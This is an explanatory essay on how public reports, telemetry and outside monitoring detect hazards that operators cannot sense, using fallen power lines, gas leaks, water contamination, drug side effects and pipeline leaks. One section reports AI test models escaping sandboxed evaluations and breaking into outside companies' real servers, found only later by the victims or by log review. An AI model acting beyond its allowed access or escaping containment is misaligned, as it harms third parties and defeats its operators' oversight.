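# Public reports, telemetry and third-party monitoring as the main way to detect hazards operators cannot sense

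## Why some hazards stay invisible to the operator

A power line that breaks and falls on dry ground can stay live for a long time without the operator knowing. Most of the neighbourhood still has electricity, the circuit looks normal from the control room, and the wire may not spark. Small gas leaks can go unnoticed in much the same way, and so can an AI system acting on someone else's computers. These hazards send no automatic signal to the people who could stop them. They are discovered because a passer-by phones, because someone has installed the right sensor and reads it, or because an outsider is deliberately watching. Power and gas companies have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI developers ran into it publicly in 2026.

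The *operator* is the organisation that runs a system and can stop or repair it, such as a utility, a pipeline company or an AI developer. The term refers to whoever runs the system causing the hazard, so when an AI model breaks into another firm's servers, the operator is the developer running the model, not the firm that owns the servers. *Telemetry* is data about a system's state that instruments or software automatically collect and send to the operator. A *public report* is a message about a suspected hazard from someone outside the operator who came across it, such as a resident, a bystander or a user. *Third-party monitoring* is deliberate observation by a body outside the operator, using its own instruments, data or access.

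The *first identifier* of an incident is whoever or whatever noticed it first. The *main channel* for a hazard is the one that a safety arrangement relies on to notice most cases in time to act. The two can differ. For example, a utility may rely on its own equipment to detect fallen wires but learn of a particular one from somebody walking a dog.

### How a live wire escapes the protection

Electrical protection mostly responds to excessive current. A fuse contains a metal strip that melts when the current through it gets too high. A relay measures the current and signals a circuit breaker to open when it exceeds a set threshold. This works well for most faults. If a branch pushes two wires together in the air, very little limits the current between them, so it rises high enough for the fuse or breaker to cut it off. Hayes, Hou and Fischer (2019), in *Understanding Ground Fault Detection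 Sensitivity and Ways to Mitigate Safety Hazards*, cite an average of 1,530 amps for a single wire shorted to ground with no resistance in the way, and recorded extremes of 250 and 5,000 amps.

The resistance of the ground limits the current that flows from a fallen wire. A typical North American distribution circuit of 12.5 kilovolts has about 7,200 volts between one wire and the ground. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so if the path into the earth has a resistance of 200 ohms, the current is 7,200 / 200, or 36 amps. At 20,000 ohms it is about a third of an amp. Real fallen wires cover that whole range. *Live Downed Conductor Detection RD&D*, from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, gives currents often below 50 amps and sometimes as low as a few hundred milliamps. The current depends largely on what the wire lands on and how wet it is. *High-Impedance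 Fault Detection* (Hou, 2009) lists surfaces ranging from reinforced concrete, with a resistance of about 95 ohms, to asphalt and dry sand, with no measurable current.

Ordinary electricity use, rather than the relay's sensitivity, usually limits how low a utility can set the threshold. A modern digital relay can measure a few thousandths of an amp. But three live wires carry power along a feeder, the line that runs out from a substation, and customers don't draw equally from all three, so the currents don't fully cancel. Engineers call the remainder residual current. A fault to ground also produces residual current. On most North American circuits, the return current from customers and the current from a fault travel back to the substation by the same paths, partly through a neutral wire and partly through the earth, so a relay measuring the total cannot separate them. The utility therefore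 has to set the threshold above the worst imbalance it expects, for instance when a large side branch is out of service. Otherwise it would black out the feeder when there is no fault.

Hayes and colleagues simulate such a case. One of the three wires has lost part of its load, so the relay reads 20 amps of residual current before any fault occurs. When that same wire touches the ground through 200 ohms, about 36 amps flow into the earth, but the reading falls to 18 amps. The fault current takes the place of the missing load, so the feeder appears slightly better balanced than before. Hayes and colleagues concede that this exact situation may be rare. The underlying problem is not rare, because the everyday imbalance can mask any smaller fault.

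Engineers call this a high-impedance fault, impedance being the counterpart of resistance for alternating current. PSRC's *Protection Methods Used to Reduce Wildfire Risk*, a report by protection engineers in the professional society IEEE, gives 1,000 ohms or more as a rule of thumb. It also defines a high-impedance fault as one with an impedance so large that relays working from ordinary current and voltage measurements cannot detect it. The 200-ohm fault above is well under 1,000 ohms but meets this second definition, which is more useful for working out who will notice a fault.

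Newer circuits also have this problem. *A Novel Open Phase Detection Method with Synchronized Phasors for Distribution Systems* (2026) still describes conventional protection as generally not sensitive enough for these faults. It adds that the broken end farther from the substation can stay live too, because current flows back into it through customers' transformers or from generators on their premises. According to EPRI, customers' generation can keep a fallen wire live in a storm even when the feeder's main protective device is open.

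It is hard to say how many fallen wires stay live. The most concrete count comes from a sample of 3,605 faults at the Pennsylvania utility PP&L, published in 1989. According to a 2022 EPRI technical brief, broken wires made up 11% of those faults, and the wire stayed live in about a third of those cases. That is 3.4% of all faults, or some 120 live wires on the ground. GE Grid Solutions, a manufacturer of protection equipment, quotes a researcher who says that no good statistics exist, but that crews told him up to a third to a half of fallen lines were still live when they arrived. The PP&L figure of about a third looks like the safer estimate, although it is old and comes from one company. Crews' recollections are weaker evidence than a count, and a manufacturer of protection equipment has a reason to print the larger number.

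Manufacturers now sell devices that look for other signs of a fallen wire, such as arcing, but these detect only some cases, so utilities also ask the public to report fallen lines. EPRI Journal's *Live Wire* (2018) found that most utilities publicise a number to call, but judged that this did not fully solve the problem. National Grid's *Downed power line safety* tells customers always to assume that a fallen line is live, and EWEB, a utility in Oregon, warns that a line may be live even if it neither sparks nor sizzles. EPRI's *Detecting Live, Downed Conductors* lists emergency calls, weather and loss of voltage among the data that control rooms will need to combine. Hou had come to a similar view in 2009, concluding that a substation device is not enough to detect a wire on asphalt or dry sand, and that a complete solution needs both sensors along the line and calls from customers.

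### The chain from hazard to action

After a hazard begins, someone or something has to notice a sign of it, somebody has to confirm the sign, and someone able to act has to be told before action follows. A fuse combines nearly all of these steps, because the current that reveals the fault also melts the fuse and cuts the power. When a power line falls across a road, the steps are split among several people. A resident sees the line and phones, a dispatcher sends a crew, the crew checks whether the line is live, and the control room switches it off. If the resident wrongly assumes that a neighbour has already called, no crew is sent.

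Telemetry can detect a fault days before anyone can confirm what is wrong or where. *A Case Study* (Akers, Ooten and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault at PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. A relay and a fault recorder raised alarms, but crews patrolled the line and found nothing. Three days later the relay raised alarms again. Engineers suspected a voltage regulator and sent a team to run it through all its settings, but got no reaction. They made progress only after noticing that the feeder had lost about 30 kilovolt-amperes of load at the time of the arcing. That loss matched a particular transformer, and nearby customers' meters had recorded power-loss alarms. At the transformer, the crew found a loose connecting wire that had overheated and welded itself to a fuse mount.

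If an operator cut the power at every sign of trouble without waiting for confirmation, everyone on the circuit would lose electricity with each false alarm, including people who depend on it for their safety.

### Three kinds of blindness

The fallen wire is a case where *the signal is too weak for the instruments*. The relay works and is in the right place, but the signal is too small to distinguish from normal variation in the load. A better sensor can help if there is some signal to find. On asphalt there may be none, and then only a sensor farther down the line or a person who sees the wire can detect the hazard.

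In other cases the harm happens where the operator has no instruments. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's own monitoring software flagged the break-in by correlating security signals. The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which an AI model takes actions by itself, and it had moved through several clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face could not tell whose model was behind it. Five days after the disclosure, it became public that models OpenAI was testing for hacking skill had escaped from a sealed test environment and caused the break-in. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity on its own side, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*. But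 the damage and the detailed record of it were on Hugging Face's machines, where more sensitive instruments at OpenAI would not have reached, so OpenAI needed someone there to notice the damage and report it.

Sometimes the operator already has the signal on record, but nobody reads it or takes it seriously. OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to do a log review, a search of stored activity records after the event. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August, in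 a search of 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic did not need a new sensor to find any of these incidents.

Operators can also overlook a recorded hazard because they have too many records to check. Akers and colleagues warn that if a utility sets its detectors to catch as many high-impedance faults as possible, it may get hundreds of alarms from every device. Crews cannot investigate several alarms a week, so the utility starts to ignore them. Greater sensitivity alone may therefore not solve the problem, because a weak signal can reach the control room and still not be investigated.

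### Four measures

Any comparison of public reports, telemetry and third-party monitoring has to start with the *share of cases found*, which is the number of hazards a channel detects divided by the total number of hazards. The total is hard to know because records of who noticed a hazard first cover only the hazards that somebody eventually found. Suppose residents were the first to identify 60 of 100 known fallen wires, or 60%. If another 50 wires never entered the records, the residents' true share is 60 out of 150, or 40%. A channel can also have a high share of the known cases simply because the other channels detect few hazards.

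*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a hazard until someone who can act on it knows about it. It was around three months for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents and at least six months for the January one. Whether a delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the hazard does damage. EPRI describes a method that finds broken wires by querying customers' electricity meters, and it can take 15 minutes for an operator to locate the problem and switch off the line. That may be soon enough to save a pedestrian but is probably too late to keep dry grass from catching fire.

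A *false alarm* is an alert or report with no real hazard behind it. False alarms are hard to count accurately. When a patrol finds no visible cause for a high-impedance alarm, the utility usually files the event as false or indeterminate, but Akers and colleagues point out that most of the faults their detectors pick up are not permanent. Some of the "false" alarms were presumably real faults that had stopped before the crew arrived. How much a false alarm matters also varies. A utility that tells people to treat every fallen wire as live will get calls about dead ones, and it accepts the wasted trips because otherwise someone might touch a live one.

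The remaining measure is *whether the finder can reach someone able to act*. A resident with the utility's phone number can. Hugging Face could clean up its own servers and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it could not ask the operator to stop the agent until it knew who the operator was. Operators can also have trouble reaching the organisations affected. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, but when it published its account that Thursday, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

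## How detection by public report works

A public report alerts the operator to a hazard only if several steps all succeed. A person has to be near the hazard, notice some sign of it, recognise the sign as dangerous, know whom to tell and take the trouble to tell them. Whoever takes the call then has to believe the caller and pass the report to someone who can act.

### A smell of liquorice in Charleston

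On 9 January 2014 a tank at Freedom Industries, a chemical distributor in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked nearly 11,000 gallons of a coal-processing liquid into the soil and the Elk River. The region's waterworks drew water about 1.5 miles downstream. According to CSB (2017), the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, the site had no leak detection system, so the smell was the only warning of the leak.

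At about 5:00 in the morning, a shift commander in the city's fire department noticed a strong smell of liquorice over a very large area. The main ingredient in the tank, MCHM, comes in two forms. According to *Methyl-Cyclohexane Methanol (MCHM) Isomer-Dependent Binding on Amorphous Carbon Surfaces*, people can smell one of them at 0.06 parts per billion in air. They need about 2,000 times as much to smell the other. If the tank had held something with a weaker smell, the first sign might have been illness.

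Recognising the smell as a danger took longer. The state's environmental agency received its first complaint at 8:16, more than three hours after the fire officer noticed the smell. The complaint was about an unknown odour near a motorway junction about 1.5 miles from the tank. More complaints came through the county's 911 centre from 9:29. Freedom became the suspected source, and state inspectors arrived there at 11:05 in response to the complaints. Eighteen of the 19 people on the company's roster worked at that site, but an employee told the company's president that a tank was leaking only at about the time the inspectors arrived.

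The inspectors phoned the water company at 11:56 and wrongly described the chemical as a flocculant, which waterworks routinely use to make particles clump together. It was a frothing agent for separating coal from rock. The water company also heard that only 1,000 gallons had escaped, and it assumed that its filters would cope. Its supervisor drove to the site, waited for a safety data sheet, which printer trouble had delayed, and told his managers about the mistake at 1:42. By 4:00 the smell had come through the filters. At 5:45 the company told its customers, some 300,000 people, not to use their tap water.

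Nearly 13 hours passed between the first time anyone is known to have noticed the smell and the warning, and almost six of those hours came after the news had reached the water company. An earlier first call would have helped, as would an inspector who knew what was in the tank. According to the CSB, the company could not close its intake without cutting off the area's water for firefighting and sanitation. An earlier and more accurate message would mainly have let residents stop drinking the water sooner.

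### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose that *n* people are exposed to a hazard and that each has a chance *q* of completing every step. The chance that one particular person fails is 1 − *q*. If the witnesses act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

*q* is usually small because it is the product of five probabilities. Someone near the hazard must perceive it, recognise it as a hazard, know whom to tell, bother to report it, and find someone who believes the report. If each step succeeds 55% of the time, *q* is 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 0.05.

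If each witness independently has a 5% chance of reporting a hazard (*q* = 0.05), the chance of at least one report is 23% with five witnesses, 95% with 59 and 99% with 100. A wire that falls across a shopping street will probably bring a call within minutes, but one on a farm track may lie there until someone walks into it.

The formula also suggests that a publicity campaign helps more when a hazard has a few witnesses than when it has a crowd. If everyone knew whom to call, *q* would rise to about 0.09, and the chance that at least one of five witnesses calls would rise from 23% to 38%. With 100 witnesses, the chance would barely change, because a call was already almost certain.

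But witnesses are often not independent, and then the formula overstates detection. Suppose a third of hazards come and go while everyone nearby is asleep, and each witness has a 7.5% chance of reporting any other hazard. The average *q* is still 0.05, but 100 witnesses now detect only 67% of hazards rather than 99%, because extra witnesses don't help when everyone is asleep. With five witnesses, detection falls only from 23% to 22%. The error is largest for big crowds, where the formula predicts that almost every hazard will be detected.

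Crowds can also lower *q* directly if each person assumes that somebody else has called, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an extreme case, *q* might fall in inverse proportion to the size of the crowd, from 5% among five witnesses to 0.25% among 100. The larger crowd would then have a 22% chance of producing a report, about the same as the group of five. Real crowds probably do better, since some people will call however many others are present, and one worried neighbour can prompt others to pay attention. Still, a utility that applies the formula to the number of potential witnesses will get an upper estimate of the chance of a report.

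### Giving gas a smell

Gas companies raised *q* by changing the hazard itself, adding strong-smelling chemicals called odorants to natural gas, which has no colour or smell of its own. In 1937 natural gas collected unnoticed beneath a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing nearly 300 people according to Welker, a vendor of gas equipment. The Texas legislature responded the same year by letting the state's Railroad Commission make rules on odorants (Nebraska State Fire Marshal, *Natural Gas Odorization*). Kimbril (2025) writes in *Odorization Issues*, training slides for Alabama's pipeline operators, that the only purpose of odorants is to warn the public of a possible problem.

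US law requires gas to smell strongly enough that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect it at one-fifth of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air at which it can ignite (eCFR, *Odorization of gas*). For propane the limit is 2.1% gas in air, so people must be able to smell it at 0.42% (Kenny, 2021, *Odorant Level Verification Regarding Jurisdictional LPG Systems*). They must be able to smell natural gas at around 1%. Someone who notices the smell at the legal threshold has some time to leave, because the concentration must still rise fivefold before the gas can burn.

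The rule covers the distribution lines that serve homes. It applies to the larger transmission lines, with exceptions, only in more built-up areas, where more people are around to smell a leak.

Too much odorant can cause problems. In a letter of interpretation from the US pipeline regulator, De Leon raises the concern that leak complaints make people less worried when they do smell gas. Dimethyl sulphide, one of the odorants discussed in the letter, largely avoids this problem because its smell levels off as the dose rises. An adequate dose is three-quarters of a pound to one pound per million cubic feet, and the smell does not become excessive until four or five pounds. The Iowa Utilities Commission (2022) quotes an older federal interpretation, from 1973, that operators should not vary the odorant so much that they cause "unwarranted public reaction".

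Few other hazards have had as much work done on every step of public reporting as gas leaks. The odorant helps people recognize a leak as well as perceive it. In Charleston, a liquorice smell could have had many causes, but gas utilities have taught their customers that a rotten-egg smell means gas. They also tell people whom to call. In Washington, DC, *Natural Gas Leaks in the District of Columbia*, from the utility regulator DCPSC, lists two numbers, 911 and the gas company's emergency line, and tells residents to get out before using a phone, since a spark could ignite the gas. Federal rules that Kimbril cites require operators to respond promptly to reports of a gas smell in or near a building.

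People can still miss the smell of leaking gas. CenterPoint Energy, a gas utility, warns that some people have a weak sense of smell and that cooking or a musty basement can mask the odour. People also temporarily stop noticing the smell after a while in a room with gas (olfactory fatigue). Because these failures affect individuals, a second person, such as a visitor, may notice a leak that the resident no longer can.

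In odour fade, the gas itself loses its odorant. CenterPoint Energy describes this as rare and lists rust or moisture in the pipe, new pipe, steel and larger pipes, long periods with little flow, and certain dry soils among the causes. The witness formula does not hold in this case, because odour fade lowers *q* for everybody near the leak at once. Odour fade may matter most for leaks from buried pipes, because the smell can disappear in soil. DCPSC warns that gas from these leaks can travel through the soil and seep into a house through cracks in the foundations.

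DCPSC recommends a gas alarm near the ceiling as a backup, and tells people to look for dead plants above a pipe or bubbles in puddles and to listen for hissing. The gas company also checks for leaks with instruments, but it covers the whole city only once every three years. Business districts and some other places are surveyed more often. Elsewhere, a leak that opens just after a survey could go almost three years without another instrument check. DCPSC (2026) counted 1,499 leaks in the city's system in 2025, about 951 of them hazardous, but its figures don't show who found each one.

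### Complaints as an alarm for drinking water

After an attack or accident contaminates drinking water, customers may notice a strange taste before any instrument detects a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested whether a utility could turn their complaints into a dependable alarm in a pilot at Greater Cincinnati Water Works. Its *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluates the pilot with data from January 2008 to June 2010. Previously, the utility relied on experienced staff to notice an unusual number of complaints. The pilot added a water-quality option to the phone menu, and later a separate choice for taste, odour or appearance. Software checked the number of calls every minute. By the end of the pilot, four such calls on a weekday, or six over two days, set off an alert.

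No contamination incident occurred during the pilot, so EPA also simulated attacks on a computer model of the city's pipes. Of the 17 contaminants in the study, only six had a taste or smell that customers could notice. The modellers ran 564 attacks with those six, and complaints set off an alert in every one. In 547 of the attacks, or 97%, complaints gave an alert before any other part of the warning system, such as water-quality sensors or health data. By then, a median of 81 simulated customers had taken in the contaminant. In more than 92% of the attacks, the number was below 500.

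The simulation also shows that detection is slower when everyone is asleep. When an attack began while people were using a lot of water, the first alert came after 32 minutes on average. When it began at a time of low demand, such as midnight, the average was 404 minutes, because nobody tasted the water until morning. The contaminant was still in the pipes at breakfast, so sleep delayed detection without preventing it. The delay gave instruments more time to detect the contaminant before anyone complained, but they did so in only 17 attacks, 15 of which began when demand was low.

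The perfect score should be discounted because EPA's modellers assumed that a certain share of the people who noticed something would call, that every caller would choose the right menu option, and that investigators would find no innocent explanation. They also modelled contamination strong enough to do serious harm. For the toxic chemicals, they defined the critical concentration as one that gave an adult who drank a litre a 10% chance of dying. For each chemical that customers could taste or smell, this was at least four times the concentration at which they could detect it. The simulation is good evidence of how fast calls would add up, but because the modellers assumed the share of people who would call, it is weak evidence of how many would.

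Customers could not notice the remaining 11 contaminants before falling ill, much as the user of an AI system may see no sign of what it is doing elsewhere.

Requiring several calls also lowers the chance of detection given by the witness formula. One hundred independent witnesses with a *q* of 0.05 have a 99% chance of producing at least one call, but a 74% chance of producing the four calls that Cincinnati's weekday alarm needed. EPA found that almost everyone in the area could in principle complain, since about 96% of households had a telephone, but *q* depends on more than access to a phone.

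In everyday operation, the alarm detected two real events, both minor. In August 2008, two customers complained of a strong chlorine taste, and the investigator found chlorine levels somewhat raised but still within the acceptable range. In January 2009, two customers on the same street reported cloudy, bad-tasting water, which the investigator traced to the utility's work nearby. EPA counts these two events as 0.38% of all alerts.

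### How much goes unreported

Medicine has better data on how often people report what they come across. Once a drug is on the market, regulators depend largely on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists or patients choose to send when they suspect a side effect. *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* describes this as the primary method of monitoring new medicines. Researchers can estimate how many side effects go unreported by monitoring patients closely, counting their side effects, and checking how many were reported.

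According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review covered 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of drug side effects that go unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was somewhat lower, at 85%.

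Doctors often fail to report even the most alarming cases. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which the national monitoring programme received reports for only 4%. Doctors can hardly overlook such a reaction, so it seems more likely that they did not know whom to tell or did not take the trouble to report it. The same review cites a single Australian centre with reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. One centre may not be representative of a whole country, but the gap suggests that local practice matters a great deal.

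*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that 34% of health workers did not know how to report. Others may fear blame, which regulators try to address by promising confidentiality or immunity.

The median of 94% unreported corresponds to a *q* of 0.06, close to the 0.05 in the worked example. If a side effect affects 100 patients, the witness formula gives a 99.8% chance of at least one report, even though about 94 of the cases never reach the regulator. If it affects five, the chance is 27%. Spontaneous reports can therefore reveal a common side effect while being useless for counting cases. They fail to reveal even a common one if doctors generally mistake it for a symptom of the disease, since the same mistake then keeps all 100 cases from being reported. A single report will also rarely convince anyone that the drug is to blame.

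Because so much goes unreported, a rise in reports is hard to interpret. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) notes that reports in Ghana rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018. Better reporting is a more plausible explanation than a tenfold increase in harm. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a 2.6-fold rise in serious reactions reported to the US drug regulator between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the growth in outpatient prescriptions. That rise could reflect more harm, more reporting or both.

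### Sorting the calls

The person who takes a report has to decide quickly how seriously to treat it. In Cincinnati, a customer service representative took two to four minutes to speak to a caller and log a water quality complaint. A chemist then took about 15 minutes to decide whether to send someone to take a sample. At night, callers reached a phone menu with instructions to ring back in business hours unless they had an emergency, so they had to judge the urgency themselves.

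When enough complaints set off an alert, the investigator checked whether the callers described similar problems and lived close together. If so, the investigator checked for utility work in the area, then reviewed water-quality data and recent changes in operation. The utility treated contamination as possible and brought in its emergency manager only when none of this explained the complaints. EPA found that staff took a median of 5 to 10 minutes to dismiss a false alert. In drills and exercises with simulated contamination, they took between 11 and 57 minutes to conclude that contamination was possible.

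Duplicate calls need different handling for different hazards. A second call about a fallen wire mainly helps locate it, and the dispatcher should match it to the first call so that two crews aren't sent. With contaminated water, the repetition of calls is the warning sign, and a call centre that merged them too early would miss it. Software can also create duplicate alerts. The two chlorine complaints of August 2008 contributed to five separate alerts in Cincinnati because several detection rules counted the same calls.

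Many false alerts there had routine causes. Complaints rose each spring when the fire department flushed the hydrants, which could cloud the water. In January 2009 alerts jumped when customers in a routine testing programme called to have their samples collected. The utility raised its thresholds and split the phone menu so that general questions and calls about rusty water or low pressure no longer counted. False alerts then settled at a manageable five to seven a month or fewer. A parallel Cincinnati pilot that monitored 911 calls and ambulance data also had too many false alarms until its staff tightened the criteria, according to *911 and EMS data for detection of drinking water contamination* (2010). With a stricter threshold, however, more people drink contaminated water before an alert goes off.

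Callers' descriptions are a weak basis for sorting reports. *Source water odor in one reservoir in hot and humid areas* reports that 27 of the 43 people who complained about their tap water in southern China in May 2017 could not describe the smell precisely. The researchers had to use a structured smell test to identify it as mainly earthy and musty. Callers may also mistake a real smell for a sign of danger. In Charleston, many residents still smelled the chemical in their water when tests found 50 parts per billion, a twentieth of the level health officials considered safe. CSB investigators looked into some of the complaints about liquorice smells made in the weeks after the spill, but could not attribute any directly to the original release or to a renewed leak from the tanks.

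Malicious reports are harder to identify because a convincing false report sounds like a real one. Cincinnati's phone-menu counts did not record location, so a prankster who called four times on a weekday and chose the right option could presumably have triggered an alert. The later checks would limit the damage, since invented complaints would have to come from neighbouring addresses and match one another, and a water sample can be tested without relying on what callers say. A hoax does more harm where people must act before anyone can check the report, as with a reported gas leak in a crowded building.

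If call centres demanded more evidence from every caller, they would also turn away honest ones. If half of all genuine callers gave up or were not believed, a *q* of 0.05 would fall to 0.025, and the chance of getting at least one report from five witnesses would drop from 23% to 12%. For a fallen wire or a gas leak, a few wasted trips are usually less harmful than a missed report.

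## How detection by telemetry works

Telemetry can detect a hazard at midnight in an empty field, where a public report is unlikely. But operators installed most of their instruments to run the system, not to find faults in it, so the readings usually show a hazard only indirectly. For example, a drop in pressure could mean a hole in the pipe or a pump that has just stopped, and someone has to work out which.

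### Inside a pipeline control room

An oil pipeline can run for hundreds of miles, and its control room may be in another country. Meters measure the flow where oil enters and leaves the line, and sensors at the pumping stations measure pressure. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings in real time and displays them to controllers, who can operate the pipeline's equipment remotely. *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2006), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how well companies use these systems to find leaks.

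The simplest leak alarm sounds when pressure falls below a set limit. For *Leak Detection Study*, written for the US pipeline regulator, Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) interviewed nine operators of liquid pipelines, all of whom used such alarms. The operators conceded that these alarms catch large ruptures at best. A leak near a pump or either end of a line barely changes the pressure.

Most operators therefore add computational pipeline monitoring (CPM), software that uses the SCADA readings to calculate whether any oil is missing. Its basic method is a balance:

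suspected leak rate = inflow − outflow − rate of change of the fluid stored in the line

Suppose 10,000 barrels of oil an hour enter a pipeline and 9,700 leave it. If the amount of oil in the line is growing by 200 barrels an hour, the remaining 100 barrels an hour are a suspected leak.

The stored amount changes because oil compresses slightly under pressure, the pipe wall stretches, and oil expands as it warms. No meter measures it directly, so the software estimates it from pressure and temperature at a limited number of points. The estimate is least accurate when conditions change quickly, as they do when a controller starts or stops the line. Gas compresses far more than oil, so the balance is much harder to use on gas pipelines. The five gas transmission companies that Shaw and colleagues interviewed relied on pressure alarms instead.

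### How much oil the meters can hide

According to Shaw and colleagues, the combined error of a pipeline's flow meters is rarely better than about 1%. At a flow of 10,000 barrels an hour, that is 100 barrels an hour. If the true leak is 80 barrels an hour, the leak rate calculated from the meters could be anything from −20 to 180, and the controller cannot tell the leak from a slightly inaccurate meter. A leak of 100 barrels an hour would spill 2,400 barrels in a day.

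Better software can find a leak sooner, but it can't reduce the size of the smallest detectable leak, which depends on the meters. That minimum size rises with the flow, so larger leaks can go undetected on busier pipelines. On a power line, the everyday imbalance in the load similarly limits how small a fault the relays can detect.

Leaks above the floor still take time to detect, because the software also has to allow for error in its estimate of the stored oil. Suppose that error can reach 500 barrels. Over *T* hours, a leak of *L* barrels an hour removes *L* × *T* barrels, while errors can account for up to 100 × *T* + 500 barrels. The controller can be sure that oil is missing only once the loss exceeds the possible error, after 500 / (*L* − 100) hours.

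| Leak (barrels an hour) | Time until the loss is certain | Oil lost by then (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 30 minutes | 550 |
| 600 | 1 hour | 600 |
| 200 | 5 hours | 1,000 |
| 110 | 50 hours | 5,500 |
| 100 or less | never | no limit |

In this example, the smaller leaks spill more oil. Real systems raise alarms before a leak is certain, and many run several balances at once, with a short window for big leaks and a longer one for small leaks.

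Sensors outside the pipe avoid the problem by detecting the escaped oil itself. Oil soaking a cable buried along the line can change the cable's electrical properties, and a perforated tube can draw in air for a vapour detector to test. Shaw and colleagues put the sensitivity of such systems at tens of barrels of liquid. But the operators they interviewed described the few they had as pilots or experiments, and said that permits and installation procedures often cost far more than the sensors. None of the nine liquid pipeline operators installed extra flow or pressure instruments purely to find leaks. Germany requires most pipelines to have two independent leak detection systems based on different physical principles, plus one that works while the line is shut. US pipelines very rarely had more than one system.

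### Why most alarms can be false

An operator that wants to catch small leaks has to set its alarm threshold close to the level of ordinary measurement error, so these errors will sometimes trigger the alarm. Because leaks are rare, even a very low rate of such errors can make most alarms false.

Suppose the software checks the balance in separate time windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a leak. The alarm sounds in 90% of the windows with a leak (its sensitivity) and in 0.1% of the windows without one (its false-alarm rate). In a million windows, 100 contain a leak, and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 999,900 produce about 1,000 false alarms. About 8% of the alarms, or 90 out of roughly 1,090, are therefore real.

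One leak per 10,000 windows is probably far too high a rate for a real pipeline. If each window lasts five minutes, that is a leak about every five weeks. At one leak per million windows, or roughly one every nine and a half years, the controller would get two false alarms a week, and only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. Another option is to wait for a second, independent check to confirm each alarm. If the check confirms 90% of the real leaks but only 1% of the false alarms, the 1,090 alarms shrink to 81 real ones and 10 false ones, so 89% are real. However, this misses nine more leaks, and the check takes time. The benefit also depends on the check being independent, because two programs that read the same faulty meter tend to be wrong at the same time.

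A controller who finds that 11 out of 12 alarms have harmless causes will come to expect a harmless cause each time. That assumption is probably right for any single alarm, but it becomes dangerous if the controller keeps making it after other evidence of a leak has appeared.

### Seventeen hours in Marshall

Enbridge ran Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown, the pipe split open in a wetland at Marshall. Three alarms appeared on the controller's screen almost at once, according to NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). About three minutes later, the computational pipeline monitoring (CPM) software raised a severe leak alarm.

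An analyst who specialised in the software attributed the alarm to column separation, in which the pressure drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and liquid no longer fills the pipe. The software was known to be unreliable in that state. The alarm then cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow. With nothing entering or leaving the line, the balance showed no missing oil, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

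The night shift took over at about 8:00 p.m. Its controller later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms to him. He restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and leak alarms began within ten minutes. He told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." He was pumping about 396,000 gallons (9,400 barrels) an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. After an hour, the staff shut the line down.

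The leak was far larger than the smallest one the meters could detect. The staff misjudged it because they thought column separation could explain the missing oil: it might be refilling an empty stretch of pipe, which the balance equation counts as storage. They could have tested this by watching the pressure, which has to rise once the pipe is full. A shift leader had estimated that filling it would take 20 minutes, but after an hour the pressure leaving the Marshall station had never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. The land around Marshall is also nearly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes elevation. Enbridge's own procedures told controllers to treat a shortfall of more than 10%, or one without a matching rise in pressure, as a confirmed leak.

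The company also required controllers to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. It had adopted the rule after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, where its controllers had also blamed column separation and kept pumping. At Marshall, the shift leader exceeded the limit by using a draft procedure that management had not approved. The NTSB found that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

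At 7:20, after the analyst on duty had called the alarms false, the controller restarted the line with a supervisor's permission and ran it for half an hour. The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the spill.

The day shift was more suspicious. Its controller found in the records that pressure at Marshall had dropped suddenly the evening before. At 10:16 a shift leader asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in such good weather somebody would notice a rupture and smell it. He was content to let the control room try a third start.

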